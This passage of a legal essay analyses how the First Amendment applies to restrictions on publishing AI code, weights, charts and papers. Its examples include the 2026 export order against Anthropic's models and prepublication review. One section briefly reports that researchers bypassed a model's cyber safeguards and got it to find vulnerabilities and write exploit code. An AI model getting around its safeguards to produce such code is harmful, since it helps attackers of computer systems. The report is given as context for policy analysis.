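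Under *O'Brien*, courts apply intermediate scrutiny to expressive conduct if the government's interest is unrelated to suppressing expression. In March 1996, a few weeks before Patel's first ruling, Judge Charles Richey accepted the government's main arguments in *Karn v. Department of State*. He assumed that the First Amendment covered the source code, but found that the government was regulating the diskette because of what it could do. Karn appealed, but the appeals court sent the case back in January 1997 without ruling on the speech claim, because the Commerce Department had taken over the licensing.

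Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department allowed him to export his printed textbook material but required a licence for the programs. A trial judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that people almost always export encryption code to give others the ability to encrypt data, not to communicate ideas. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed that decision. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. But it said that intermediate scrutiny applied and that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest. The export rules had changed by then, so the court returned the case without deciding whether the licence requirement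 was lawful.

The Second Circuit in New York went further in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted DeCSS, a program that defeats the copy protection on DVDs. Film studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids distributing such programs. The court agreed that code can be speech, but it upheld an injunction that barred Corley from posting DeCSS or linking to it. It reasoned that a recipe produces nothing until somebody reads it, decides to follow it and cooks, while a program can run almost as soon as somebody clicks a mouse. The court therefore treated the ban as a content-neutral rule about what DeCSS did.

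*Corley* is the government's best precedent for restricting the release of AI software, and it is binding in New York. But in that case Congress had defined the forbidden programs in a statute, a judge had held a trial before issuing the final injunction, and no official had general power to decide which programs the public could have. *Corley* is therefore compatible with Fletcher's ruling on licences. Congress may be able to ban a specific kind of harmful program even if it can't give an agency unlimited discretion to approve or reject programmers' work.

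### Gun files and TikTok

Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes computer files for making guns, has tested these principles in several courts. In 2013 the State Department told it to take its files offline while officials decided whether it needed an export licence. The company asked for a preliminary injunction, a trial judge refused, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal in 2016. Two of the three judges thought the public interest in national security outweighed the company's temporary loss of speech. They did not decide whether the First Amendment protected the files. Judge Edith Jones dissented because she thought the court should have decided that question, and she thought the company was likely to win.

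New Jersey then made it a crime in 2018 to distribute files for 3D-printing guns to people in the state who were not licensed or registered as manufacturers. Defense Distributed challenged that law too. In 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, upheld the dismissal of the company's First Amendment claim. The court held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, and that judges must consider what particular code communicates and how people use it. The company had not alleged enough about its files to show that they were expressive.

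That approach resembles Fletcher's more than the result suggests, since she too asked how people in the field used the code. Bernstein won that argument with many sworn statements from cryptographers. An AI developer challenging a restriction on training code should likewise submit sworn statements explaining who reads the code and what they learn from it, because the slogan "code is speech" may not be enough to get the case past its first hearing.

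The Supreme Court has not decided when code is speech, but *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) shows how it may treat a technology restriction based on national security. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the video app or have it barred from American app stores. The Court assumed that the law burdened speech but found it content-neutral, because Congress wanted to stop China from collecting data on some 170 million American users. The justices applied intermediate scrutiny, which did not require Congress to choose the least restrictive solution. They gave substantial weight to Congress's predictions about the danger and upheld the law. They stressed that the holding was narrow and that new technology called for caution.

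A government that restricted exports of model weights would cite *TikTok* to seek similar deference from the courts. It would argue that it was concerned about what a hostile state could do with the weights, whatever opinions the model expressed. But the TikTok law concerned a foreign adversary's control over a platform, and the same videos could stay up if ByteDance sold the platform. A ban on releasing weights would apply to an American laboratory that wanted to give them to other Americans, and selling the company would not lift the ban.

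*TikTok* offers much less support for suppressing OpenAI's loss curve. The Court was able to treat data collection as a problem separate from what people said in the videos. A loss curve can harm national security only if a rival learns something from it, so the government would be restricting it because of its content.

### The dispute over model weights

The academic argument about weights began in earnest when the Commerce Department was reportedly considering export controls on some AI systems. A group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla warned officials that courts might find First Amendment problems with controls on publishing weights. The law professor Rozenshtein (2024) disagreed in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. He argued that people use source code to explain ideas to each other, but use weights mainly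 to make a computer run a model. Even an expert could not read a file of several billion numbers the way a programmer reads Python.

Rozenshtein also criticized the reasoning in *Junger*, using an example from another law professor, Orin Kerr. The best way to show someone how a new padlock works may be to hand them the padlock. If an object counted as speech because it communicates ideas about itself, the First Amendment would cover every object. This is a good objection to the Sixth Circuit's wording, but it is weaker against Fletcher's test, because cryptographers write to one another in source code, which locksmiths do not do with padlocks.

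*Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) reaches the same conclusion as Rozenshtein, describing weights as predominantly functional and treating the sharing of them as conduct. Mark and Scher compare AI software to the plans of a skyscraper, which have structural and artistic parts. They expect courts to protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not the weights, which they liken to object code. They wrongly say that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code; Fletcher's panel expressly left that question open. They also wrongly describe Snuffle as a tool for finding security flaws. Neither mistake defeats their conclusion, but the case supports it less than they suppose.

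In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), Michel Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia, takes nearly the opposite view. He separates an AI system's algorithms from its weights. Algorithms are instructions, so he would usually apply only intermediate scrutiny to their regulation. The weights of a language model are data that encode a huge collection of human speech, and he would give them the strongest protection. People choose what goes into that collection, and a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. Paradis relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive, even if an algorithm does the curating.

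Paradis argues that model weights can be speech even though nobody can read them, just as music on a compact disc is speech even though a listener needs a machine to decode it. Rozenshtein's side would answer that a disc player recovers a particular song that a musician recorded, while a language model usually produces new text in response to a request its developer never saw. The same weights can also generate arguments for both sides of any question. Paradis admits that models transform their sources far more than a compression format does, but he sees no rule in existing law that makes this difference matter.

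He is right that unreadability alone can't settle the question, but his argument from curation is too broad. A chef chooses ingredients carefully and may want to say something about a region's cooking, but a food safety law is still not a law about speech. *NetChoice* concerned platforms that deliver posts for people to read, while a developer who uploads weights delivers a system that people can use to write an email, plan an attack or translate a poem. Rozenshtein better describes what the recipient gets for most large models.

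Even then, the government could not restrict weights for any reason it liked. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. Paper and ink are not speech, but a law that singles out the materials of publishing can still violate the First Amendment. Rozenshtein concedes that restricting weights might infringe the rights of people who want to use a model, although he notes that most of them reach models through a company's servers and don't need the weights. He also accepts that somebody might release weights as a protest against AI regulation, in which case intermediate scrutiny would apply.

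A rule that let developers release weights only if the model gave approved political answers would be content-based under any theory. Paradis points out that China audits both training data and model responses for this purpose.

EFF extended the "code is speech" argument to the export controls that the government imposed on Anthropic's models in June 2026, while acknowledging that AI models raise new questions. The argument is harder to make for those models than for Snuffle, because Anthropic was selling access to a service and had not tried to publish its weights.

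In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (October 2026) found it still unclear whether weights are speech, but recommended that any system for licensing them include First Amendment protections. That is sensible advice for a legislature, because a law with those protections might survive if a court later decides that weights are speech, and the government will have lost little if the court decides they are not.

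### A chart, a paper, training code and weights

A results chart is at the expressive end of the scale. No computer can run OpenAI's loss curve, and people can use it only by reading and interpreting it. The government can't use *Corley* against a chart, because the chart has no function to regulate separately from its message. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about doctors' prescribing records, the Supreme Court said that creating and sharing information is speech. A law against publishing the chart would normally face strict scrutiny.

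A paper that explains a training method is also speech, although it is more useful to a competitor than a chart. The State Department eventually conceded that Bernstein could publish his paper, and Fletcher thought Bernstein's English instructions were, if anything, closer to the core of the First Amendment than his code. Paradis notes that some courts have allowed the government to punish people who distributed instructions for tax evasion, drug-making or murder, but those cases involved help with crimes, and training an AI model is legal. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court considered a ban on giving terrorist groups training or expert advice. It refused to treat the ban as only a rule about conduct, because the ban applied when a speaker passed on specialised knowledge. The Court demanded more than intermediate scrutiny, but still upheld the ban for speech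 coordinated with those groups. The case helps a researcher who publishes a method to establish which test applies, but the researcher could still lose.

A researcher who posts a short, commented training script alongside a paper, so that others can check the result, is doing what Bernstein did. A company that sends all its production training code to a single foreign customer is mostly delivering a product, even though the code is in the same language. Courts that follow *Junger* or *Corley* would probably call both speech and apply intermediate scrutiny to a rule aimed at what the code does. The researcher would have a much stronger case than the company that the rule restricted more speech than necessary.

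Mark and Scher suggest that algorithms a company owns may receive less protection than academic ones. Ownership alone is a poor reason to protect them less. Courts give advertising less protection, but a laboratory's technical report is more like a newspaper article, which courts fully protect even though it is sold for profit.

AI is also making the boundary between papers and code harder to draw. The court in *Corley* distinguished a recipe from a program because a person has to understand the recipe and act on it. A coding agent can now read a description of a method in plain English, write the program and start the training run. Under the government's 1990s theory, that would make the paper functional, and officials could regulate it as they regulated Snuffle. Fletcher's remark about spoken commands is the best answer to that theory. If text lost its First Amendment protection whenever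 a machine could act on it, improvements in AI would eventually leave very little technical writing protected.

The weights of a large model fall at the functional end, because almost everyone who downloads them wants to run or modify the model. But a researcher might publish a network with a dozen weights to show how it adds two numbers, and readers could follow every step. Scientists who study how larger models work internally also need the weights, much as Bernstein's colleagues needed code they could compile and test. Under Fletcher's approach, evidence of such uses would strengthen a claim to protection. It would still be hard to show that a rule about powerful models was mainly a rule about speech, especially if it let approved researchers study the weights securely.

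Laboratories often release several of these things at once. Suppose a company planned to publish a chart, a methods paper, its training scripts and the model weights on the same day, and the government showed that the weights would help a hostile state attack computer networks. An order against the whole release would probably fail even under intermediate scrutiny, because the government could prevent the harm it had proved by blocking only the weights.

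## Government licences required before release

If developers needed permission before each release, the government would not have to argue over each one in court. Americans accept such requirements for many products. A company can't sell a new drug, for example, until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. But a licence requirement for speech is the oldest form of prior restraint, and courts allow it only on strict conditions. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences for two AI models, then withdrew the requirement 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it.

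### Why routine approval doesn't cure a licence

The village of Stratton, Ohio, required people going door to door to promote a cause to get a permit from the mayor. The permit was free and routinely issued, but the Supreme Court struck the rule down for religious and political canvassers in *Watchtower Bible & Tract Society v. Village of Stratton* (2002). The Court objected to making citizens tell the government of their plans and get its permission before talking to their neighbours.

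A high approval rate can hide much of the harm from licensing. It leaves out people who never applied and people who softened what they wanted to say. Officials can also punish a critic by delaying a decision rather than refusing a licence. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Court let a newspaper challenge a permit rule for its vending boxes without first applying, because a publisher that depends on a mayor's goodwill may censor itself. A laboratory that needed an agency's approval for its next model would have a similar reason not to publish a chart that contradicted the agency's view of AI progress.

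### The *Freedman* safeguards

In 1962 Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore cinema without submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state conceded that the censors would have approved it. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) because the procedure was too dangerous to speech. If the censors rejected a film, the exhibitor had to sue, and nothing guaranteed a quick answer. In one earlier case, the first court ruling came after four months and the final one after six.

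Justice William Brennan reasoned that a censor, whose job is to censor, is likely to be less sensitive to free speech than a court. He therefore required the government to go to court and prove that the Constitution does not protect the film. The censor must either grant the licence or file suit within a short period fixed in advance. Until a judge rules, any restraint may only preserve the existing situation, and the court must decide promptly. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), which concerned customs seizures of allegedly obscene material, the justices gave the government 14 days to file and the trial court 60 days to decide.

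The requirement of clear standards comes from other cases. In 1969, the Court reversed Fred Shuttlesworth's conviction for marching without a permit and held that a licensing law needs "narrow, objective, and definite standards". Without them, a judge can't tell whether an official refused a licence for a good reason or because of the speaker's opinions.

Courts relax the *Freedman* rules when officials have no reason to examine what the applicant wants to say. Chicago required a permit for park events with more than 50 people and listed its grounds for refusal, such as an incomplete application or a clash with another booking. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court required only adequate standards and effective court review. It has also been more lenient about business licences for adult bookshops and cinemas if the criteria are neutral, partly because a business that wants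 to open has good reason to sue. The Ninth Circuit relaxed the rules for a different reason in *Twitter v. Garland*, because the company wanted to reveal the government's own secret demands. A government that licenses AI models would therefore argue that it was inspecting a machine, over the developer's objection that it was inspecting speech.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They shared the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against cyberattacks and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners. Three days later the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He wrote that it now needed a licence to export either model to any country or release it to any foreign person "wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's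 letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties and explained how to apply for a licence, but did not say why the restrictions were necessary.

The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, although permanent residents are exempt. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was switching off both models for everyone, because it had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time.

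The dispute began with a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as saying that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic considered the bypass minor, and wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code.

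According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risks. He said that another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was responsible for such assessments. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Their agreement makes the emergency harder to understand, though officials may have had evidence that Anthropic never saw.

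On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted organisations from the order's requirement for Mythos 5. He wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

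Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised designated agencies expanded early access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. The government thus gained influence over later releases without issuing a rule or winning a lawsuit. Even a company confident of winning in court might have accepted such a deal, because its product stayed off the market while it negotiated.

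### The stated authority

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets the department notify a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department had often sent such letters privately to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Nobody had used the military-intelligence rule to restrict every foreign person in the world.

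The department also had to treat use of a model as an export. A Fable 5 customer sends a question over the internet and receives an answer but not the weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked that power.

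The department's best reply relies on distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the rules let a company release object code to foreigners in the United States, even though an expert can sometimes work back from it to the source code. Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they help someone build a cyberweapon. That theory would justify controlling dangerous answers better than it would justify banning a Canadian from using the model to draft a contract.

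### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose, California, company, builds drafting software for lawyers using Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued that rivals would overtake it during the suspension and that it could never recover its position. Anthropic did not join the suit.

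Legion alleged that the government had exceeded its authority under three statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). One was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents use to impose sanctions. Since 1988 the Act has not authorised them to restrict trade in "informational materials", such as books and films, and Legion argued that this exemption applied to the directive.

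Legion's argument is worth considering even though Lutnick relied on a different statute, because the Export Control Reform Act also forbids the department to control items that the sanctions law exempts. A stronger objection is that the Treasury Department, which enforces most sanctions, applies the exemption only to material that already exists, and a model's answer doesn't exist until someone asks a question. The exemption also excludes some information that the government controls for national security reasons.

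The government withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and no ruling or dismissal had come to light by early December 2026. The government could argue that the case is moot because there is no longer an order to cancel. Legion could cite *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), in which the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit after the government removed him from its No Fly List, because officials had not shown that they wouldn't put him back. Kessler's testimony would help Legion make that argument, because he told the House committee that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

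### The letter measured against the safeguards

A court would apply *Freedman* only if the licence restricted speech, and the courts have not settled whether access to a commercial model counts as speech. If it does, the June 12 letter would fail every part of the *Freedman* test.

The lack of standards is the clearest failure. On June 18 four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked what criteria he would use to grant a licence or restore access, who would decide, and whether other public models had the same capability. Without an answer, another developer couldn't know how to avoid a similar order. Rozenshtein called Lutnick's letter "standardless", and noted the suspicion that the administration was punishing a company already fighting the Pentagon in court.

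Lutnick set no end date for the order. The export regulations normally allow up to 90 days to resolve a licence application, which is a long time to keep a three-day-old AI model off the market. Lutnick also didn't need a judge's approval before the order took effect. Congress has largely exempted export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people usually use to challenge federal agencies, so Legion's claim under that Act faces a serious obstacle. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded their powers, but those claims are harder to win.

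Anthropic had to apply for permission and persuade officials that its product was safe. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. In 1971, by contrast, the government had to bring the Pentagon Papers cases to court itself, and three levels of courts ruled on them in just over two weeks. The restriction on Fable 5 lasted longer than that without any judge ruling on it.

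The government could reasonably argue that it had to act quickly. If someone had unlocked a powerful cyberweapon, waiting even a few days for a hearing could have been dangerous. But *Freedman* already allows a brief restraint while a court considers the matter. An emergency could justify acting first and filing suit the next morning, but not an indefinite order with no stated reasons.

### Executive Order 14409 and the accord

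Ten days before the letter, President Donald Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which directs agencies to design a voluntary system for reviewing models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests. Developers may then give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The relevant section states that it authorises no mandatory licence or preclearance for developing, publishing or releasing new models.

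The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts that the order does not impose licensing, and warns that a voluntary system will miss dangerous models if their developers decline to take part. Others doubt that developers can decline. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the system "voluntary in form", and the Center for American Progress considers it de facto licensing. Kessler's remark about "tools" supports the sceptics, because he made it when a congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward. The order's disclaimer gives developers limited protection, since it prevents officials from claiming licensing power under that section but leaves the department's older export powers in place.

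The agencies had to design the framework by August 1. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the government still hadn't published it more than two months later. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell which models it covered or whether developers could share them with foreign governments. Such secrecy might be acceptable in a truly voluntary programme, but it would be nearly enough to invalidate a compulsory licence for speech, because applicants can't meet a standard they aren't allowed to read.

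On September 29 the president and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. On December 3 the White House announced deadlines for implementing it. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. None of these reported commitments requires a company to get approval before publishing research. But auditors will probably learn a lot about research acceleration, and the terms on which they can discuss it will matter.

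### The export exclusion for published information

The export rules that Lutnick used against Anthropic generally don't apply to information that is already public. Under section 734.7 of the regulations, unclassified technology or software is "published" once someone makes it available to the public without limiting its further distribution, for example in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. The exclusion also covers a manuscript sent to co-authors, editors or reviewers with the intention of publishing it. A related section excludes the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. There are exceptions, including for some encryption software.

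Harvard Law Review links the published-information exclusion to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. Justice Department lawyers who reviewed weapons export rules in 1978 and 1981 had the same concern, that a licence for "exports" could become a licence to publish at home. The exclusion also has a practical basis, because an export licence for a public website's contents would protect nothing when anyone in the world can read them. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) makes a similar point about model weights, which developers can't control once they have published them.

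OpenAI's loss curve fits the exclusion easily. It probably wouldn't count as controlled technology anyway, since the rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use something, and a rival couldn't learn how to do any of these from a curve. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have used the exclusion for Fable 5, but the case for that is much weaker because customers only got access to the software and never received it.

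Under the exclusion, an engineer who emails an unpublished method to one foreign colleague may be making a deemed export if the government controls that kind of technology, while an engineer who posts the method publicly generally is not. This distinction makes sense if the purpose is to protect public debate, but it is a poor way to keep secrets. A future administration could try to close the gap by amending the regulation, but it would then have to defend in court a rule that required scientists to get permission to publish.

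### Approval to run a model and approval to publish a paper

A licence requirement for operating a dangerous model could plausibly survive a First Amendment challenge. The government would argue that it was licensing what the model does, as it does with aircraft, and a Lawfare essay defends restrictions on weights in this way. If a court agreed and the licensing criteria were neutral, it might require only the standards and court review that Chicago's park permits needed. Officials would lose that lenient review if they refused a licence because they disliked the model's political answers. Customers could also argue that an order cut off their own means of speaking and learning, as an American user of Fable 5 might have done in June.

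A rule requiring approval for papers on research acceleration would be content-based, so cases about content-neutral permits, such as *Thomas*, would not help the government. Even perfect procedures would not easily solve this problem. *Freedman* concerned the screening of films for obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect. Its safeguards help a court separate protected speech from unprotected speech, but they don't remove protection from true statements about AI.

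The government would therefore have to prove a substantive reason for blocking each paper. It would be very unlikely to succeed against a paper that measures AI progress. It would have a better case against a paper describing a particular method that let a hostile state quickly build a cyberweapon. Even then, officials would have to explain why every other author in the field should wait for permission when the government could ask a court to stop the one dangerous paper. Their best answer is that they can't sue over a paper they haven't seen, and that a lawsuit comes too late once the paper is online. This is a serious argument, but it applies to every secret that a private person might publish, and accepting it would bring back general licensing of the press.

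Drug regulation shows that the government can license a product without licensing the publication of research about it. A company can't sell an experimental drug without approval, and federal rules forbid it to promote the drug as safe or effective before then. But those rules include a clause stating that they aren't meant to restrict the full exchange of scientific information, including the publication of findings. A licence for AI models could include a similar clause for measurements and papers.

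### Designs for a lawful licence

Mark and Scher assume for the sake of their proposal that the First Amendment protects AI software or its outputs. They would require clear criteria for granting or refusing a licence, prompt decisions, and access to judicial review, and the government would have to justify each refusal. They accept that blocking a research paper would require much more, because papers are clearly protected speech. Vagle also wants First Amendment protections in any licence for model weights.

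Both proposals are close to what Anthropic said it wanted. In its June statement, the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for outside assessments of models and protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set the standards and the procedure.

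In such a law, Congress might define the dangerous capability and require developers to submit any model that reached the threshold. The agency would have 14 days to approve the release or sue, and the developer could release the model if the agency missed that deadline. If the agency sued, a judge would examine the evidence, including classified evidence, and rule within 60 days. A first ruling could therefore take up to 74 days. The Supreme Court set the same limits for customs seizures in 1971, but a court might want shorter ones for AI, since a model can lose much of its commercial value in 74 days.

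The threshold is the hardest part to design. Officials have good reasons to keep some cyber tests secret, because a published test could show attackers what to look for and help developers train models to pass it. But if the whole standard were classified, a developer could not predict whether it would get a licence, and the public could not tell whether officials treated companies equally. As a workable compromise, the government could publish the capability being tested and the passing score, keep the individual test questions secret, and let the developer's lawyers see them under a court order. The law should also state that a licence to release a model gives the agency no power over what the developer publishes about it.

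## Employees, leaks and punishment after publication

Licences and injunctions block publication in advance. Officials can also enforce secrecy agreements or punish people for revealing information. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, explains that the government turned to secrecy contracts because espionage charges were hard to prove. Private employers, whom the First Amendment does not bind, also use such contracts.

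### Secrecy promises to the government

Victor Marchetti worked for the CIA from 1955 to 1969, eventually as executive assistant to its deputy director. When he joined, he promised not to reveal classified information without written permission. After resigning, he published a spy novel and offered *Esquire* and six other publishers an article about his experiences. The government sued, and a trial judge ordered him to submit anything he wrote about the agency or intelligence before releasing it.

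Marchetti appealed to the Fourth Circuit. In *United States v. Marchetti*, Chief Judge Haynsworth (1972) upheld the substance of the order. The Pentagon Papers decision did not protect Marchetti, because he had learned the secrets in a position of trust and had agreed to keep them. But the CIA could delete only classified information that he had obtained on the job and that was not already public. It had to respond within 30 days, and he could then seek court review of its decision.

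That review was narrow because a judge could check only whether a passage was classified and whether it had become public, not whether the CIA had been right to classify it. Judge Craven, a member of the panel, would have let courts overturn arbitrary classifications. His concern looks justified. According to MTSU's *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*, the government first demanded 339 deletions from Marchetti's next book, then settled for 168 after negotiating with his lawyers.

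Frank Snepp, another former CIA officer, published a book about the agency's work in South Vietnam without submitting it for review. The government won its lawsuit against him even though it conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court gave the government all his profits from the book, including about $60,000 he had already received in advances. The majority reasoned that a former agent who relies on his own judgment may reveal something that the agency, with its broader knowledge, would have recognised as harmful. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the three dissenters, objected that a book without classified information had not damaged the government's interest in secrecy.

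The Court decided the case summarily and dealt with the First Amendment mainly in a footnote. There it called the agreement a reasonable way to protect a vital interest and said the CIA could have imposed reasonable restrictions on its employees even without one. In another footnote, the Court assumed that if an author and the agency disagreed about a passage, the agency would have to seek an injunction, whereas Haynsworth had put the burden of going to court on the author.

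### What prepublication review covers

Five former officials challenged the whole prepublication review system in 2019, in *Edgar v. Haines*. Judge Niemeyer (2021) compared the system to a funnel, because authors must submit a broad range of material but reviewers should remove only a little of it. The CIA requires review of anything that mentions intelligence activities on a subject about which the author had access to secrets. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence requires its people to submit any publication that discusses national security. The National Security Agency (NSA) requires review only when an author doubts that the material is unclassified and approved for release.

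The agencies aim to finish most reviews in about a month, but those targets are not binding. The CIA took 11 months to review a book by Melvin Goodman, one of the plaintiffs. Another plaintiff, Richard Immerman, appealed within the government and was able to publish about 80 percent of what reviewers had cut. The Fourth Circuit still found the rules reasonable on their face because it thought a few slow or excessive reviews did not make the entire system unconstitutional. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2022, according to the Knight Institute's *Edgar v. Haines*.

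Niemeyer also held that the officials had waived their right to object to review by signing the agreements. That is hard to reconcile with *Marchetti*, in which the same court had said that signing did not surrender the right of free speech, and that the agreement was enforceable only because it did not violate that right. The ACLU's *Edgar v Haines Reply to Brief in Opposition* (2022) also pointed out that many of the duties came from agency rules and not from the contracts, and a person can hardly waive an objection to a rule by signing a form that doesn't contain it.

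Authors can still sue over particular deletions, as the lawyer Kel McClanahan told Federal News Network. Their best argument would be that the government never had a claim to the information. In *McGehee v. Casey* (1983), the D.C. Circuit let the CIA censor secrets that a former officer had learned at work, but said the government has no legitimate interest in censoring unclassified material. The Fourth Circuit allowed broader restrictions in 2021, when it accepted Pentagon rules that also protect some sensitive unclassified information.

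### Security clearances inside AI laboratories

A security clearance is the government's decision that a person may see classified information. An AI engineer might need one to work on a defence contract. Before seeing any classified information, she must sign Standard Form 312, which bars her for life from disclosing it without authorisation. To see some intelligence material, she must also sign Form 4414, which requires her to submit for government review any writing, even fiction, that contains such material or that she has reason to believe derives from it.

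Neither form covers her employer's research as such. A loss curve doesn't become classified just because the engineer who plotted it holds a clearance, and she can publish it if the laboratory agrees.

Her position is more awkward if her government work and her laboratory work overlap. Suppose she has read a secret assessment of how fast Chinese laboratories are catching up, and then wants to publish her own estimate based on public data. She may have to submit the article so that reviewers can check whether it draws on the assessment. Readers who know she has a clearance may also think her estimate confirms what the government believes. Judge Haynsworth recognised this danger in the Fourth Circuit's opinion in *Alfred A. Knopf, Inc. v. Colby*, the sequel to Marchetti's case, which distinguished a reporter's guess from a statement by someone in a position to know. In 2021 the court used the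 same reasoning to let agencies delete facts that newspapers had already printed but officials had not confirmed.

The Pentagon's rule could reach further into a laboratory because it applies to contractors as well as employees, and its definition of official information includes anything that "relates to" information in the department's custody. If a laboratory had sent the Pentagon its training figures, a contractor's engineer might have to submit an article about those figures for review at least ten working days before publication. The department would have a weak case for deleting numbers that the laboratory had produced independently, but even a review that changed nothing would delay the article.

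The engineer could also lose her clearance, and courts have rarely second-guessed such decisions since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). If her job requires a clearance, the threat of losing it may keep her quiet more effectively than a lawsuit.

Some AI lab employees already have lifelong duties to the government when they are hired. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic recruiting from the intelligence agencies. A former CIA officer who joined OpenAI would need the CIA's review before publishing an article about how foreign spies target AI companies, but not one about pretraining loss, unless it also discussed intelligence.

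In December 2026 the NSA was considering whether to require security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive work on cryptography, and it wanted a first look at significant code-breaking findings, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The reporters could not establish whether either measure would be a formal requirement. They noted that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. One of their sources said some foreign cryptographers feared that classification would bar them from seeing their own work.

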